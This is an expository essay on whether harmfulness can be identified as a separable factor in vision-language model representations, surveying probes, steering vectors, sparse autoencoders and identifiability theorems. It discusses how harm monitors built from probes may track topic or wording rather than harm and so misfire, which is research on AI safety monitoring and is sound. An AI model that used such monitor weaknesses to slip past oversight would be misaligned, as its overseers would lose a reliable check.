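# Can harmfulness be identified as a separable factor inside multimodal model representations?

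## What it would mean for harmfulness to be a separate factor

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text together and answers in text. As it processes an input, it computes a series of vectors, called hidden states, on which its answer depends. These vectors carry information about what the input depicts or is about (its content) and the form in which it arrived (its modality). They may also carry information about its harmfulness, meaning whether complying with the input would cause or assist harm, according to the labels in the dataset being used. Researchers want to know whether they can separate harmfulness from content and modality. If they can, a monitor built from text examples might also work on photographs and on topics its builders never considered. If they cannot, a monitor meant to detect harm may actually detect a topic such as weapons, so that it flags a museum's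 weapons catalogue and misses a harmful request on an unfamiliar subject.

### One request on its way through a model

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a fireworks igniter and asks, "How do I wire this so that it fires reliably from a distance?" The photograph first goes to a vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors. In Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the encoder cuts an 896 by 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, produces a vector for each, and averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A projector then maps these 256 "visual tokens" into the space where the language model represents words. Gemma 3's projector is a single linear layer. *LatentLens* (2026) lists small multilayer networks and attention-based modules as the usual alternatives.

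A tokenizer splits the question into words and word fragments, and the model looks up a vector for each. The image and question vectors then form one sequence, which passes through the layers of the language model. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the image vectors come first. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already at each position. A hidden state is this running total, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026) define in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* as the sum of a token's input vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to the chosen layer.

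One request therefore produces many hidden states. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 34 layers, so 256 visual tokens and a question of 20 text tokens produce 276 × 34 = 9,384 of them. Anyone making a claim about the representation of harmfulness has to specify which hidden states they mean. Position matters because no position can draw on text that comes after it. If the image comes first, the hidden states at image positions cannot reflect the question, while those at the last token can reflect both the question and the image. Many researchers use the hidden states at the last token for that reason. Others average over all positions, as Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*.

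### Latent factors and the tools for finding them

The idea of a separate factor comes from causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that assumes a few unobserved variables, called latent factors, generated the data. For the igniter request, these might be content $c$, modality $m$ and harmfulness $s$. A mixing function $g$ combines them into pixels and words, $x = g(c, m, s)$, and the model turns $x$ into a hidden state, $h = f(x)$. The task is to recover $s$ from $h$ without knowing $g$.

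Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that, without further assumptions, no method can separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. If every harmful request in a dataset is a photograph and every harmless one is typed, we can't tell harm from modality using that dataset alone. Identifiability theorems state which assumptions are enough to separate concepts.

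In practice, researchers search trained models with simpler tools. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from hidden states; a linear probe computes a weighted sum $w^\top h$ and compares it with a threshold. A difference-in-means direction is even simpler to compute. It is the mean hidden state of the harmful examples minus that of the harmless ones, $v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Wehner and colleagues prefer matched pairs that differ only in the target concept, since any other difference between the two groups also ends up in $v$. For example, a direction that compares refused requests with answered ones will capture refusal, which differs from harmfulness because a model can refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

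Steering uses such a direction to change the model's behaviour. In the standard form, given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the experimenter replaces $h$ with $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. The experimenter can also remove the part of $h$ that lies along $v$.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$, a decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$, and training minimises

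$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, if anything, from the inputs that activate it.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The statement that harmfulness is a separate factor can mean any of the following:

- Harmfulness is readable: a probe predicts it from hidden states, on examples outside the probe's training data.
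- Harmfulness is disentangled: the readout does not move when content or modality changes and harmfulness stays the same.
- Harmfulness is selectively controllable: an edit to the hidden states changes the model's harm judgement and little else.
- Harmfulness is identified: the recovered variable is the true latent factor, up to a stated ambiguity. A thermometer with an unmarked scale identifies temperature in this sense, up to the choice of unit and zero point.

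*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for safety tests of VLMs. It separates detectability, dependence on the image-text combination, sensitivity to intervention, and selectivity, but has no counterpart to identification.

Park and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight VLM, show that a signal can be readable without being disentangled. They tested implicit toxicity, where an image and a text look harmless apart but are harmful together. A probe on the hidden states classified inputs as benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic with 88.2% accuracy, even on groups of examples held out of its training. When they removed the images, the average probability that the probe assigned to implicit toxicity rose slightly, from 0.812 to 0.824. If the probe had been detecting the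 harm itself, that probability should have fallen, because this kind of harm depends on the image. The probe had evidently learned something in the text that correlates with the label.

The readable signal also did not allow selective control. Switching off the one or two top-ranked SAE features left the implicit-toxicity score nearly unchanged, and editing along cruder directions lowered the score only when it also badly damaged the classification of benign inputs. These results cover one layer and the edits tested, and another edit might do better.

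Such a gap is generally to be expected, because the best linear probe corrects the difference in means for how examples vary within each class. Its direction is $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, so it gives weight to whatever helps cancel noise. This makes the probe more accurate, but adding the noise-cancelling component to a hidden state does not strengthen the concept. Sadeghi and Becker tested a continuous range of directions between the difference in means and the probe direction on three text-input tasks and models, at a fixed level of side effects. For truthfulness and sentiment, directions closer to the difference in means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

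Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained SAEs on the hidden states of two small language models. Most features tracked only one concept, but steering the best feature for a concept also changed other concepts. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the target concept by the summed effects on all the others, and its averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across SAE types and models. Summing many small effects lowers the score, but their maps of the individual effects also show clear changes in unrelated concepts.

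Being able to control a model's output with a steering vector does not identify that vector as the "real" direction. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) assume that adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the output by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each component of the hidden state. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and no observation of the output can show which is the real direction. The argument is local, since $J$ varies with the prompt and a vector that does nothing on one prompt may matter on another. Their experiments with Llama and Qwen models are consistent with it. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector made a negligible difference to five traits on average. For sentiment in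 Llama, two extraction methods gave vectors pointing in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the outputs barely differed. The algebra does not depend on this sentiment result, which is weaker evidence than it seems because two vectors that both do very little would also produce similar outputs.

A model may also represent a variable that it never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments on models whose training data had the same value of a linguistic property in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the hidden states. Harmfulness could likewise be identified in a model's representations without affecting what the model does.

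### Why harmfulness is an awkward candidate

The igniter request is harmless if a licensed display technician sends it and dangerous if the sender is building a bomb, though the photograph and words may be identical. Requests with both legitimate and harmful uses are called dual-use requests.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) discusses a text-only version of the case. Two prompts ask for the same details of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic charge. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other asks outright how to light the charge at a distance. OpenAI's model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second, although neither expresses a wish to hurt anyone. OpenAI later changed its test for such topics from whether the request sought instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would materially lower the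 barrier to harmful action. Given the same first prompt, GPT-5, which was trained under the new approach, withheld the figures and offered general safety guidance. The new test also defines harm as a property of the response, so a hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any response exists, can hold at most a prediction of that harm.

Intent can vary while content stays the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. The user's circumstances can vary too. In the benchmark from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), the safety of a response depends on the user's vulnerabilities, which the model is not given. If a label depends on facts that are absent from the input, no readout of the hidden states can recover it fully. Harm can also arise only when an image and a text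 are combined, as in the datasets of individually safe images and texts that *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses for evaluation.

Harm labels also depend on the labeller's policy. Developers of guard models, which screen inputs for other models, acknowledge this. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes its harm categories as one deployment policy, not as a general account of harm. *SingGuard* (2026), a guard for images and text, has a default policy of more than 80 risk types, but it is also trained on altered policies with labels changed to match, so its verdict on an input depends on the policy in force.

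The harm label seems to be a function $y = \ell(c, i, u, p)$ of content, intent, the user's circumstances and a policy. This fits poorly with treating harmfulness as a latent factor that helped generate the data, because somebody determines the label afterwards. Intent can be such a factor, since a bomb-maker may phrase things differently from a technician. A probe that fits one dataset's labels has learned $y$ under that dataset's $p$, and some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its classifier's errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels.

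None of this makes harm arbitrary. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, most of them chosen as borderline. In separate regressions, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in the ratings, and the raters' traits with their interactions explained 7%, so the ratings depended more on the prompt than on who was rating it. People can still disagree sharply about images. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports a generated image of "a person with schizophrenia" that some demographic groups rated mostly not harmful and others completely harmful.

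Li and colleagues' raters disagreed most in the middle and upper-middle of the harm scale. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately sampled prompts that a strong guard model had misjudged, and its annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.55, where 1 is perfect. This disagreement makes it hard to separate harm from content. People agree best on clear-cut cases, where the topic alone is often enough to predict the label. Cases that hold the topic fixed and vary the harm are more informative, but people disagree about them unless the prompt reveals the intent. Uppaal and colleagues got near-unanimous labels for their matched prompts by writing the intent into the wording, so a probe can score well on them by relying on the wording.

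## What identifiability theorems prove about recovering hidden factors

Matched prompts supply information that an ordinary unlabelled dataset lacks. This matters because, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999, nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) has no unique solution. Nonlinear ICA is the task of recovering statistically independent hidden factors from observations that mix them through an unknown nonlinear function. Many different sets of factors explain the same data equally well, and collecting more data does not narrow the choice.

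### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Suppose that two hidden factors generate a set of images: how dangerous the depicted object is ($z_1$) and how bright the picture is ($z_2$). Both vary independently, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

A picture with danger 1 and brightness 1 has the new coordinates (1.41, 0), and one with danger 1 and brightness −1 has (0, −1.41). The joint density of the original factors is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. If a function $g$ generates images from $z$, then the function that rotates $u$ back and applies $g$ generates the same images from $u$, with the same frequencies. Someone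 who sees only the images therefore has no grounds for preferring "danger" and "brightness" to "brightness plus danger" and "brightness minus danger".

If the mixing is linear, non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). For example, if two independent factors are each uniform between −1 and 1, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives new variables $u_1$ and $u_2$, and when $u_1$ is near its maximum, $u_2$ has to be near zero. The new variables are uncorrelated but not independent, so an algorithm that searches for independent factors can find the original axes.

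This remedy fails when the mixing is nonlinear. For any continuous factor, some increasing function makes its distribution Gaussian. One can therefore make both factors Gaussian, rotate them and then apply the inverse functions. This produces two new independent factors with the original distributions, each of which depends on both of the old ones.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen's own construction leads to a stranger conclusion, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. Given any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, one can build a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. The standard way is to compute the rank of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$:

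$$d(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1) .$$

The rank $d$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of $x_1$, so $d$ and $x_1$ are independent. Together they determine the data. Any observed variable, even the brightness of a single pixel, therefore counts as a hidden factor if independence is the only test.

Later positive results all add an assumption about the data. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used data whose factors change distribution over time, and recovered each factor up to a transformation of its own scale. The 2018 work replaced time with any observed extra variable. Both results require the factors to be independent of one another once time or the extra variable is known. This is a strong assumption because hidden factors in real data usually influence each other.

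### What a second view adds

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, dropped the demand for independence. Their data comes in pairs, such as an image and an altered copy of it. They call the factors that both members of a pair have in common "content" and those that may change "style". Because content has a different meaning here (what an input depicts), the factors common to a pair will be called the shared block, $b$. With $r$ for style and $\tilde r$ for its altered version, the pair is

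$$x = g(b, r), \qquad \tilde x = g(b, \tilde r) .$$

Both members come from the same mixing function $g$, so the model does not cover an image paired with a sentence. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended it to that case by giving each modality its own mixing function and some private factors:

$$x_1 = g_1(b, r, m_1), \qquad x_2 = g_2(b, \tilde r, m_2) .$$

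In a picture of a green teapot with the caption "A lawn green teapot is on the bottom-left", shape and position belong to the shared block. Colour is style, because the caption gives it only roughly. The lighting is private to the image ($m_1$) and the phrasing to the text ($m_2$).

The theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

- The shared block is exactly the same in both members of every pair.
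- Each style variable has some chance of changing between the two members. A variable that never changes belongs to the shared block by definition.
- The private factors are independent of everything else, including each other.
- Both mixing functions are smooth and invertible, so an observation fully determines the factors behind it.
- All factors are continuous, and their joint density is positive almost everywhere, so no region of combinations is missing from the data.
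- The researcher knows how many dimensions the shared block has, or can estimate the number.

Within those limits, factors in the shared block can correlate with each other, and the shared block can influence style. The proof does not establish whether harmfulness fits this structure.

The theorem promises block-identifiability. An encoder $f$ block-identifies $b$ if

$$f(x) = \varphi(b) \quad \text{for some invertible function } \varphi .$$

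The representation then contains all the information about the shared block and nothing else. Since $\varphi$ can be any invertible function, it may mix the factors within the block. If the block consists of shape and position, for example, each coordinate of the representation may be a blend of the two. A theorem of this kind can therefore separate the shared block from style, but not the factors within the block from each other.

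### The objective and the proof

Both papers analyse an idealised form of contrastive learning, a method that trains encoders to give matching observations similar representations and non-matching ones different representations. OpenAI's CLIP learned from images and captions in this way, and many VLMs take their vision encoder from such training. In the usual loss, InfoNCE, the encoders process a batch of $K$ pairs, and image $i$ contributes

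$$-\log \frac{\exp\{\mathrm{sim}(f_1(x_1^i), f_2(x_2^i))/\tau\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{\mathrm{sim}(f_1(x_1^i), f_2(x_2^j))/\tau\}} ,$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity measure and $\tau$ a constant. The loss is low when an image is more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch. For the proof, Daunhawer and colleagues replace this with an objective that has an alignment term and an entropy term:

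$$\mathcal{L}(f_1, f_2) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2)\| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f_1(x_1)) + H(f_2(x_2))\big) .$$

The expectation measures how far apart the two representations of a pair are. If it were the whole loss, the encoders could minimise it by mapping every input to the same point. The entropy terms $H$ prevent this by lowering the loss when the representations spread out. The encoders' outputs lie in a unit cube with one dimension for each dimension of the shared block. Entropy in that cube is at most zero, which the uniform distribution attains, so the loss can never fall below zero.

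The proof then goes as follows.

1. *A perfect solution exists.* Let each encoder invert its mixing function, keep only the shared block, and convert it to ranks with the function $d$ from the 1999 impossibility proof. Both members of a pair get the same output, and the outputs are uniform, so the loss is zero. Any other pair of encoders that minimises the loss must also reach zero, with matching and uniform outputs.
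2. *A perfect encoder ignores private factors and style.* Suppose the image encoder's output depended on lighting. Two photographs that differ only in lighting can go with the same caption. The text encoder gives that caption a single output, which cannot match both photographs. Such mismatches would have positive probability, so the loss could not be zero. A similar argument rules out style, since every style variable sometimes changes while the rest of the pair stays the same.
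3. *A perfect encoder keeps the whole shared block.* The output is now a function of $b$ alone, and it is uniform on a cube with as many dimensions as $b$. The two papers conclude that this function must be invertible.

The last step has a gap. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same step in an earlier version of *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, then replaced it after constructing a counterexample. In one such counterexample, the shared block has two variables, uniform on the unit square. The square root of the first variable gives the radius of a point in a disc, and the second gives its angle, going twice around the disc as the variable goes from 0 to 1. A smooth map then reshapes the disc into a square. The output is uniform and both encoders can compute it, so the loss is zero. Yet the points (0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) get the same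 representation, as do almost all other pairs of points that differ only by half a unit in the second variable. The assumptions of the 2021 and 2023 theorems do not rule this out.

The second step of the proof still holds, so a perfect encoder still excludes style and private factors, but it recovers the shared block only locally. Almost every value of $b$ has a neighbourhood in which different values have different representations, but two distant values may share the same one. Cai and colleagues give an extra condition on the map that restores full recovery, but the loss does not enforce it. Someone reading the representation could therefore confuse two quite different states of the world, even after perfect training.

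They also point out that the idealised objective is not the large-batch limit of InfoNCE, although earlier work treated it as such. With the usual distance-based similarity, the limit contains squared distances, and it has averages over a fixed-width kernel instead of entropies. The two objectives need not have the same minimisers. The theorems therefore apply to an objective closely related to the loss that engineers use, and experiments are needed to test whether the conclusions also hold for that loss.

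### What the encoders kept in experiments

Daunhawer and colleagues first generated artificial data, so that they knew the true factors. They trained encoders with InfoNCE and then tried to predict each group of factors from the representation with a nonlinear regression. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) when each style variable had a 75% chance of changing. The last column gives the results of repeating the test on new data, in which they shuffled the shared block so that it no longer carried any information about style. For that test they trained the encoders ten times longer.

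| Dependence in the data | Shared block | Style | Private factors | Style after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Within each group of factors | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Shared block influences style | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The encoders recovered the shared block and dropped the private factors in every case. Style could be predicted from the representation whenever the factors depended on each other, but the last column separates two different causes. Where the shared block influenced style, the regression could infer style from the shared block even though the encoder had not encoded style, and the score fell from 0.87 to 0.03 once the shuffling broke that link. Where the factors within a group correlated with each other, the score hardly changed because the encoder had encoded style. Correlated variables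 need fewer dimensions, which left room for style in the representation.

This matters for probes because an $R^2$ of 0.87 would normally count as good evidence that a representation contains a factor, yet here the factor was absent. Detecting its absence required data in which the dependence was broken.

The next experiment used rendered scenes with generated captions. Each image showed one of seven objects, such as a cow or a teapot, in one of nine positions. Shape and position formed the shared block. The object's colour was style and depended partly on its horizontal position. Rotation, background colour and spotlight position were private to the image, and the choice among five phrasings was private to the text. The experiment also varied the size of the representation.

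The encoders captured shape and position well once the representation had more than three or four dimensions. They mostly dropped the factors private to the image, whatever the representation's size. They also encoded colour when they had spare dimensions. Colour still appeared in representations with more than four dimensions after the team removed its link to position, so capacity was part of the cause. Contrary to the theorem, a classifier could also identify the caption's phrasing from the representation, with 48–80% accuracy compared with 20% for guessing among the five phrasings.

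Daunhawer and colleagues suspected that the discrete factors were the cause, since the theorem assumes continuous ones, and returned to artificial data to check. When the shared block was continuous and the style or private factors were discrete, the results matched the theorem. When the shared block was discrete and style was continuous, the encoders captured a good deal of style if the shared variables had few classes, and much less as the number of classes rose from three towards ten. This is probably because a block with few classes produces only a few distinct outputs, which cannot fill the cube. Style is partly the same in both members of a pair, so the encoder can use it to spread out the outputs with little loss of alignment. A harmful-or-harmless label has only two classes, fewer than any they tested.

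The results of an earlier experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues also departed from the theory. They trained encoders on pairs of altered copies of rendered images and tested whether the representation revealed which of seven objects an image showed. When the copies were altered only by small random crops, accuracy was 0.14, the same as guessing, although the representation revealed the background colour perfectly. When they added colour distortion to the crops, accuracy rose to 1.00. The crops had evidently preserved the object's identity, but the encoder could match them by background colour, and it learned the object only when colour distortion prevented this. According to the theorem, a perfectly trained encoder with enough dimensions would have represented both factors. In practice, an encoder can fail to learn a factor that the pairs share when another is easier to match.

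### Factors that captions omit or get wrong

Real captions are much less complete than generated ones. They may omit most of what an image shows and misstate some of the rest. Cai and colleagues model both faults. They start from a list of semantic factors, such as shape, size and colour, that an image expresses in full. A caption mentions only some of these factors (selection bias) and sometimes gets some of those wrong (perturbation bias). For example, the caption "A cat that is red color" for a large black cat omits size, changes colour and gets only shape right.

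They prove that encoders which minimise the idealised objective depend only on the factors that captions always mention and never alter. This is true even of the image encoder, although the image shows everything. Two images that differ only in an omitted factor can have the same caption, so an image encoder that distinguished them could not match the caption's representation for both. More data of the same kind does not change the result, because the captions would still omit the same factors. The researchers also relaxed the earlier models' assumption that the shared block may influence style but not the reverse, and let the semantic factors influence each other in any pattern.

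A factor that an encoder excludes can still be predicted from the representation if it correlates with factors the encoder keeps. In one simulation with ten semantic factors, the captions omitted two and sometimes altered two others. When all ten factors were independent, regressions on the representation predicted the six intact factors with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 and the other four with an $R^2$ of at most 0.01. When the factors were correlated, the $R^2$ for those four ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, even though the encoder did not use them.

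Spare encoder dimensions also affect the two faults differently. In another simulation, Cai and colleagues gave the encoders five dimensions for three intact factors, with the rest omitted and all factors independent. The omitted factors were still barely recovered, if at all, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.04. Daunhawer and colleagues found that encoders with spare dimensions do encode factors that change only some of the time. An omitted factor never helps to match an image with its caption, but a factor that is usually described correctly often does. Captions that occasionally mislabel a factor are therefore less likely to erase it than captions that always omit it.

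The researchers counted mentions of 146 visual concepts in LAION-400M, a collection of web image-caption pairs, to see how much real captions leave out. On average, 2.16% of captions mentioned a given colour and 1.63% a given object, but only 0.0003% mentioned a given stereotype. Two CLIP-type models trained on this collection classified animals and objects better than emotions and personal traits, which captions seldom mention. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because traits are also rarer in images and harder to see.

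### What next-token prediction recovers

These theorems apply at most to the vision encoder of a VLM. Researchers usually look for harmfulness in the hidden states of the language model, which learns by predicting the next token. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) studies that kind of training. In its model, a set of discrete concepts generates both a text $x$ and the token $y$ that follows it. The concepts may depend on each other in any way, and the text need not fully reveal them. The theorems about pairs assume continuous factors and invertible mixing, and this model assumes neither. Its result is approximate, however, and the approximation improves as the text and next token leave less uncertainty about the concepts.

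The argument begins with the way a language model turns its final hidden state $f(x)$ into probabilities. Each token $y$ has a weight vector $w_y$, and the model assigns

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\{f(x)^\top w_y\}}{\sum_{y'} \exp\{f(x)^\top w_{y'}\}} .$$

Choose a reference token $y_0$. The denominator cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)^\top (w_y - w_{y_0}) .$$

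Recovering a $d$-dimensional hidden state $f(x)$ requires $d$ tokens besides $y_0$ whose difference vectors $w_y - w_{y_0}$ are linearly independent. Liu and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and a trained model almost certainly meets it. Stacking the $d$ equations and solving for $f(x)$ shows that the final hidden state is an invertible linear transformation of these tokens' log-odds relative to $y_0$.

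Next, they express those log-odds through the concepts. A model trained to perfection predicts $p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} p(y \mid k)\, p(k \mid x)$, where $k$ runs over all joint settings of the concepts. After some rearrangement they obtain

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(k_i \mid x)\big]_i + a ,$$

with a fixed matrix $A$ and a constant vector $a$. The hidden state is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would give to each setting of the concepts after reading $x$. What the formula contains is thus a belief about the concepts and not the concepts themselves. For an ambiguous request, the ideal belief about the sender's intent is itself uncertain.

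This would explain why simple linear tools work on language models. If two texts differ in only one yes-or-no concept and leave little doubt about any of the concepts, their hidden states differ by approximately a multiple of one fixed direction. That direction is the same for every such pair, and a linear classifier can tell the two states apart. Difference-in-means directions and linear probes both rely on this pattern. The result depends on pairs that differ in only one concept, which Liu and colleagues describe as very hard to construct, even for human annotators.

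The approximation also needs conditions that are harder to check than diversity. One is that learning which of the chosen tokens comes next hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts. But $A$ is built from those changes, so the condition shrinks the informative part of the formula along with the error. The approximation is informative only if the error shrinks faster. The number of joint settings is also a problem. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have $2^{20}$ joint settings, about a million, while a hidden state has a few thousand dimensions. The matrix $A$ then maps many different sets of log-probabilities to the same hidden state, so in general we can't recover all the log-probabilities from it.

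Liu and colleagues ran modest tests on real models, using 27 concepts with matched pairs of examples from earlier work. For each concept, they computed the average difference between hidden states and trained a linear classifier, then compared every difference with every classifier. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each classifier aligned much more closely with the difference for its own concept than with the others. The theory predicts this, but any other result would have been surprising, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs used to compute the differences, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Liu and colleagues also trained four types of SAE on Pythia models and looked for the feature that best tracked each concept. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four types, where 1 would mean perfect recovery.

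All these models read only text. If the formula holds for a VLM, the image becomes part of the context $x$, and the concepts must account for images as well as words. The formula covers only the final hidden state, which the model multiplies by the token weights, so it gives no guarantee for the middle layers. It also assumes that the model reproduces the true distribution of its training text. Developers train chat models further to give preferred answers, such as refusals, which moves their predictions away from that distribution.

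### Matching the truth and matching another model

All the theorems so far concern absolute identifiability, in which the recovered variable matches the true hidden factor up to a stated ambiguity. Relative identifiability is weaker and requires only that two trained models match each other, again up to a stated ambiguity. It follows from absolute identifiability, because two models that both match the truth also match each other. The reverse does not hold, because two models can share the same error, just as two thermometers that are both sensitive to humidity can agree on the wrong temperature.

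For language models, relative identifiability needs no assumptions about hidden concepts. Suppose that two models with hidden states of the same size, $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$, give every token the same probability after every text. Their log-odds are then equal too. Stack the differences of token weights into the columns of matrices $W$ and $W'$, and the equation for the log-odds gives

$$W^\top f(x) = W'^\top f'(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(x) = (W^\top)^{-1} W'^\top f'(x) .$$

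Each final hidden state is a fixed linear transformation of the other. Roeder and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2020, as Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues report in *Position* (2025).

If the representations of two models differ only by an invertible linear transformation, any property that a linear probe can predict from one can be predicted equally accurately by a linear probe on the other. The transformation may change angles, so two directions that are perpendicular in one model need not be perpendicular in the other. Agreement between models up to such a transformation therefore cannot establish that the directions for two concepts are geometrically separate.

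Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and how similar their representations are is an empirical question. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on much the same representation regardless of architecture, training objective or type of data. Ciernik and colleagues found that year that representations from self-supervised training are often, but not always, similar. Reizinger and colleagues argue that existing theory cannot be used to determine when convergence occurs, because almost all of it assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible loss. Lyu and Fu's 2022 analysis of how one of the conditions for nonlinear ICA behaves with a finite sample is one of the few exceptions.

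## Whether the theorems' conditions hold for harmfulness

The theorems about image-caption pairs have different implications for a factor depending on whether the image and caption express it in the same way. Their implications for harmfulness therefore depend on how it appears in the training pairs, and there are four possibilities.

### Four places where harmfulness could sit

If captions always accurately convey how harmful a picture is, harmfulness $s$ belongs to the shared block along with content $c$. A perfect encoder then keeps both but may mix them. Separating harmfulness from content requires learning from labelled examples, and the theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can do it.

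Labelled examples may not be enough either, because a perfect encoder recovers the shared block only locally. In Cai and colleagues' counterexample, raising the second variable by half a unit leaves the representation unchanged. If inputs counted as harmful whenever that variable exceeded 0.5, almost every harmful input would share its representation with a harmless one, and no probe could do better than guessing. The example is contrived, but it satisfies the theorem's conditions.

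More realistically, captions may omit harmfulness. The caption of a photograph of a knife on a kitchen table would probably read the same whether or not a toddler could reach the knife. A perfect image encoder would then not represent the difference, even though the photograph shows it. A probe might still predict harm from factors that the encoder keeps, such as the presence of a knife. It would do well on ordinary photographs but fail on pairs that show the same objects in a safe and a dangerous arrangement. A more basic difficulty is that a captioned photograph usually contains no request, so there is nothing harmful to comply with.

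Harmfulness can also be specific to one modality. A user might attach an ordinary photograph of a house and write that they plan to burgle it. The image encoder gives the photograph the same output whatever the text says, so a text encoder that always matches that output must leave the plan out. This argument only needs the same photograph to come sometimes with the plan and sometimes without it. The theorems themselves have a stricter condition that fails here, because they require factors private to one modality to be independent of everything else, and a plan to burgle is not independent of houses.

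Finally, harm may depend on the image and text jointly. The instruction "Put this container on the stove" and a photograph of a full petrol can are each harmless, but together they describe a fire hazard. The theorems assume that each member of a pair fully determines the factors behind it, and they recover what the two members have in common. Here neither member determines the harm alone, and the two need not have anything in common, so the theorems give no guarantee. Later layers could combine "petrol" from the image with "stove" from the text, but no result about pairs shows that they do, or that the combination lies along a single direction. The theorem about next-token prediction lets a concept depend on the whole context, but it is approximate and covers only the final hidden state.

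### Why isolating harmfulness takes labels

An encoder that recovers only harmfulness needs pairs in which harmfulness is the whole shared block. The two inputs in each pair must be equally harmful, and every other factor must differ in at least some pairs. For example, a typed request for help with stalking could be paired with a picture of a half-finished counterfeit banknote, and a bread recipe with a photograph of a bicycle. Such pairs do not occur naturally, so someone has to construct them, which requires first deciding which inputs are harmful.

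These pairs contain nearly the same information as a set of labels. If we draw a line between the two inputs in each pair, no line joins a harmful input to a harmless one, so with enough pairs the inputs fall into two clusters. Anyone who knows the label of one input in each cluster then knows the label of every input.

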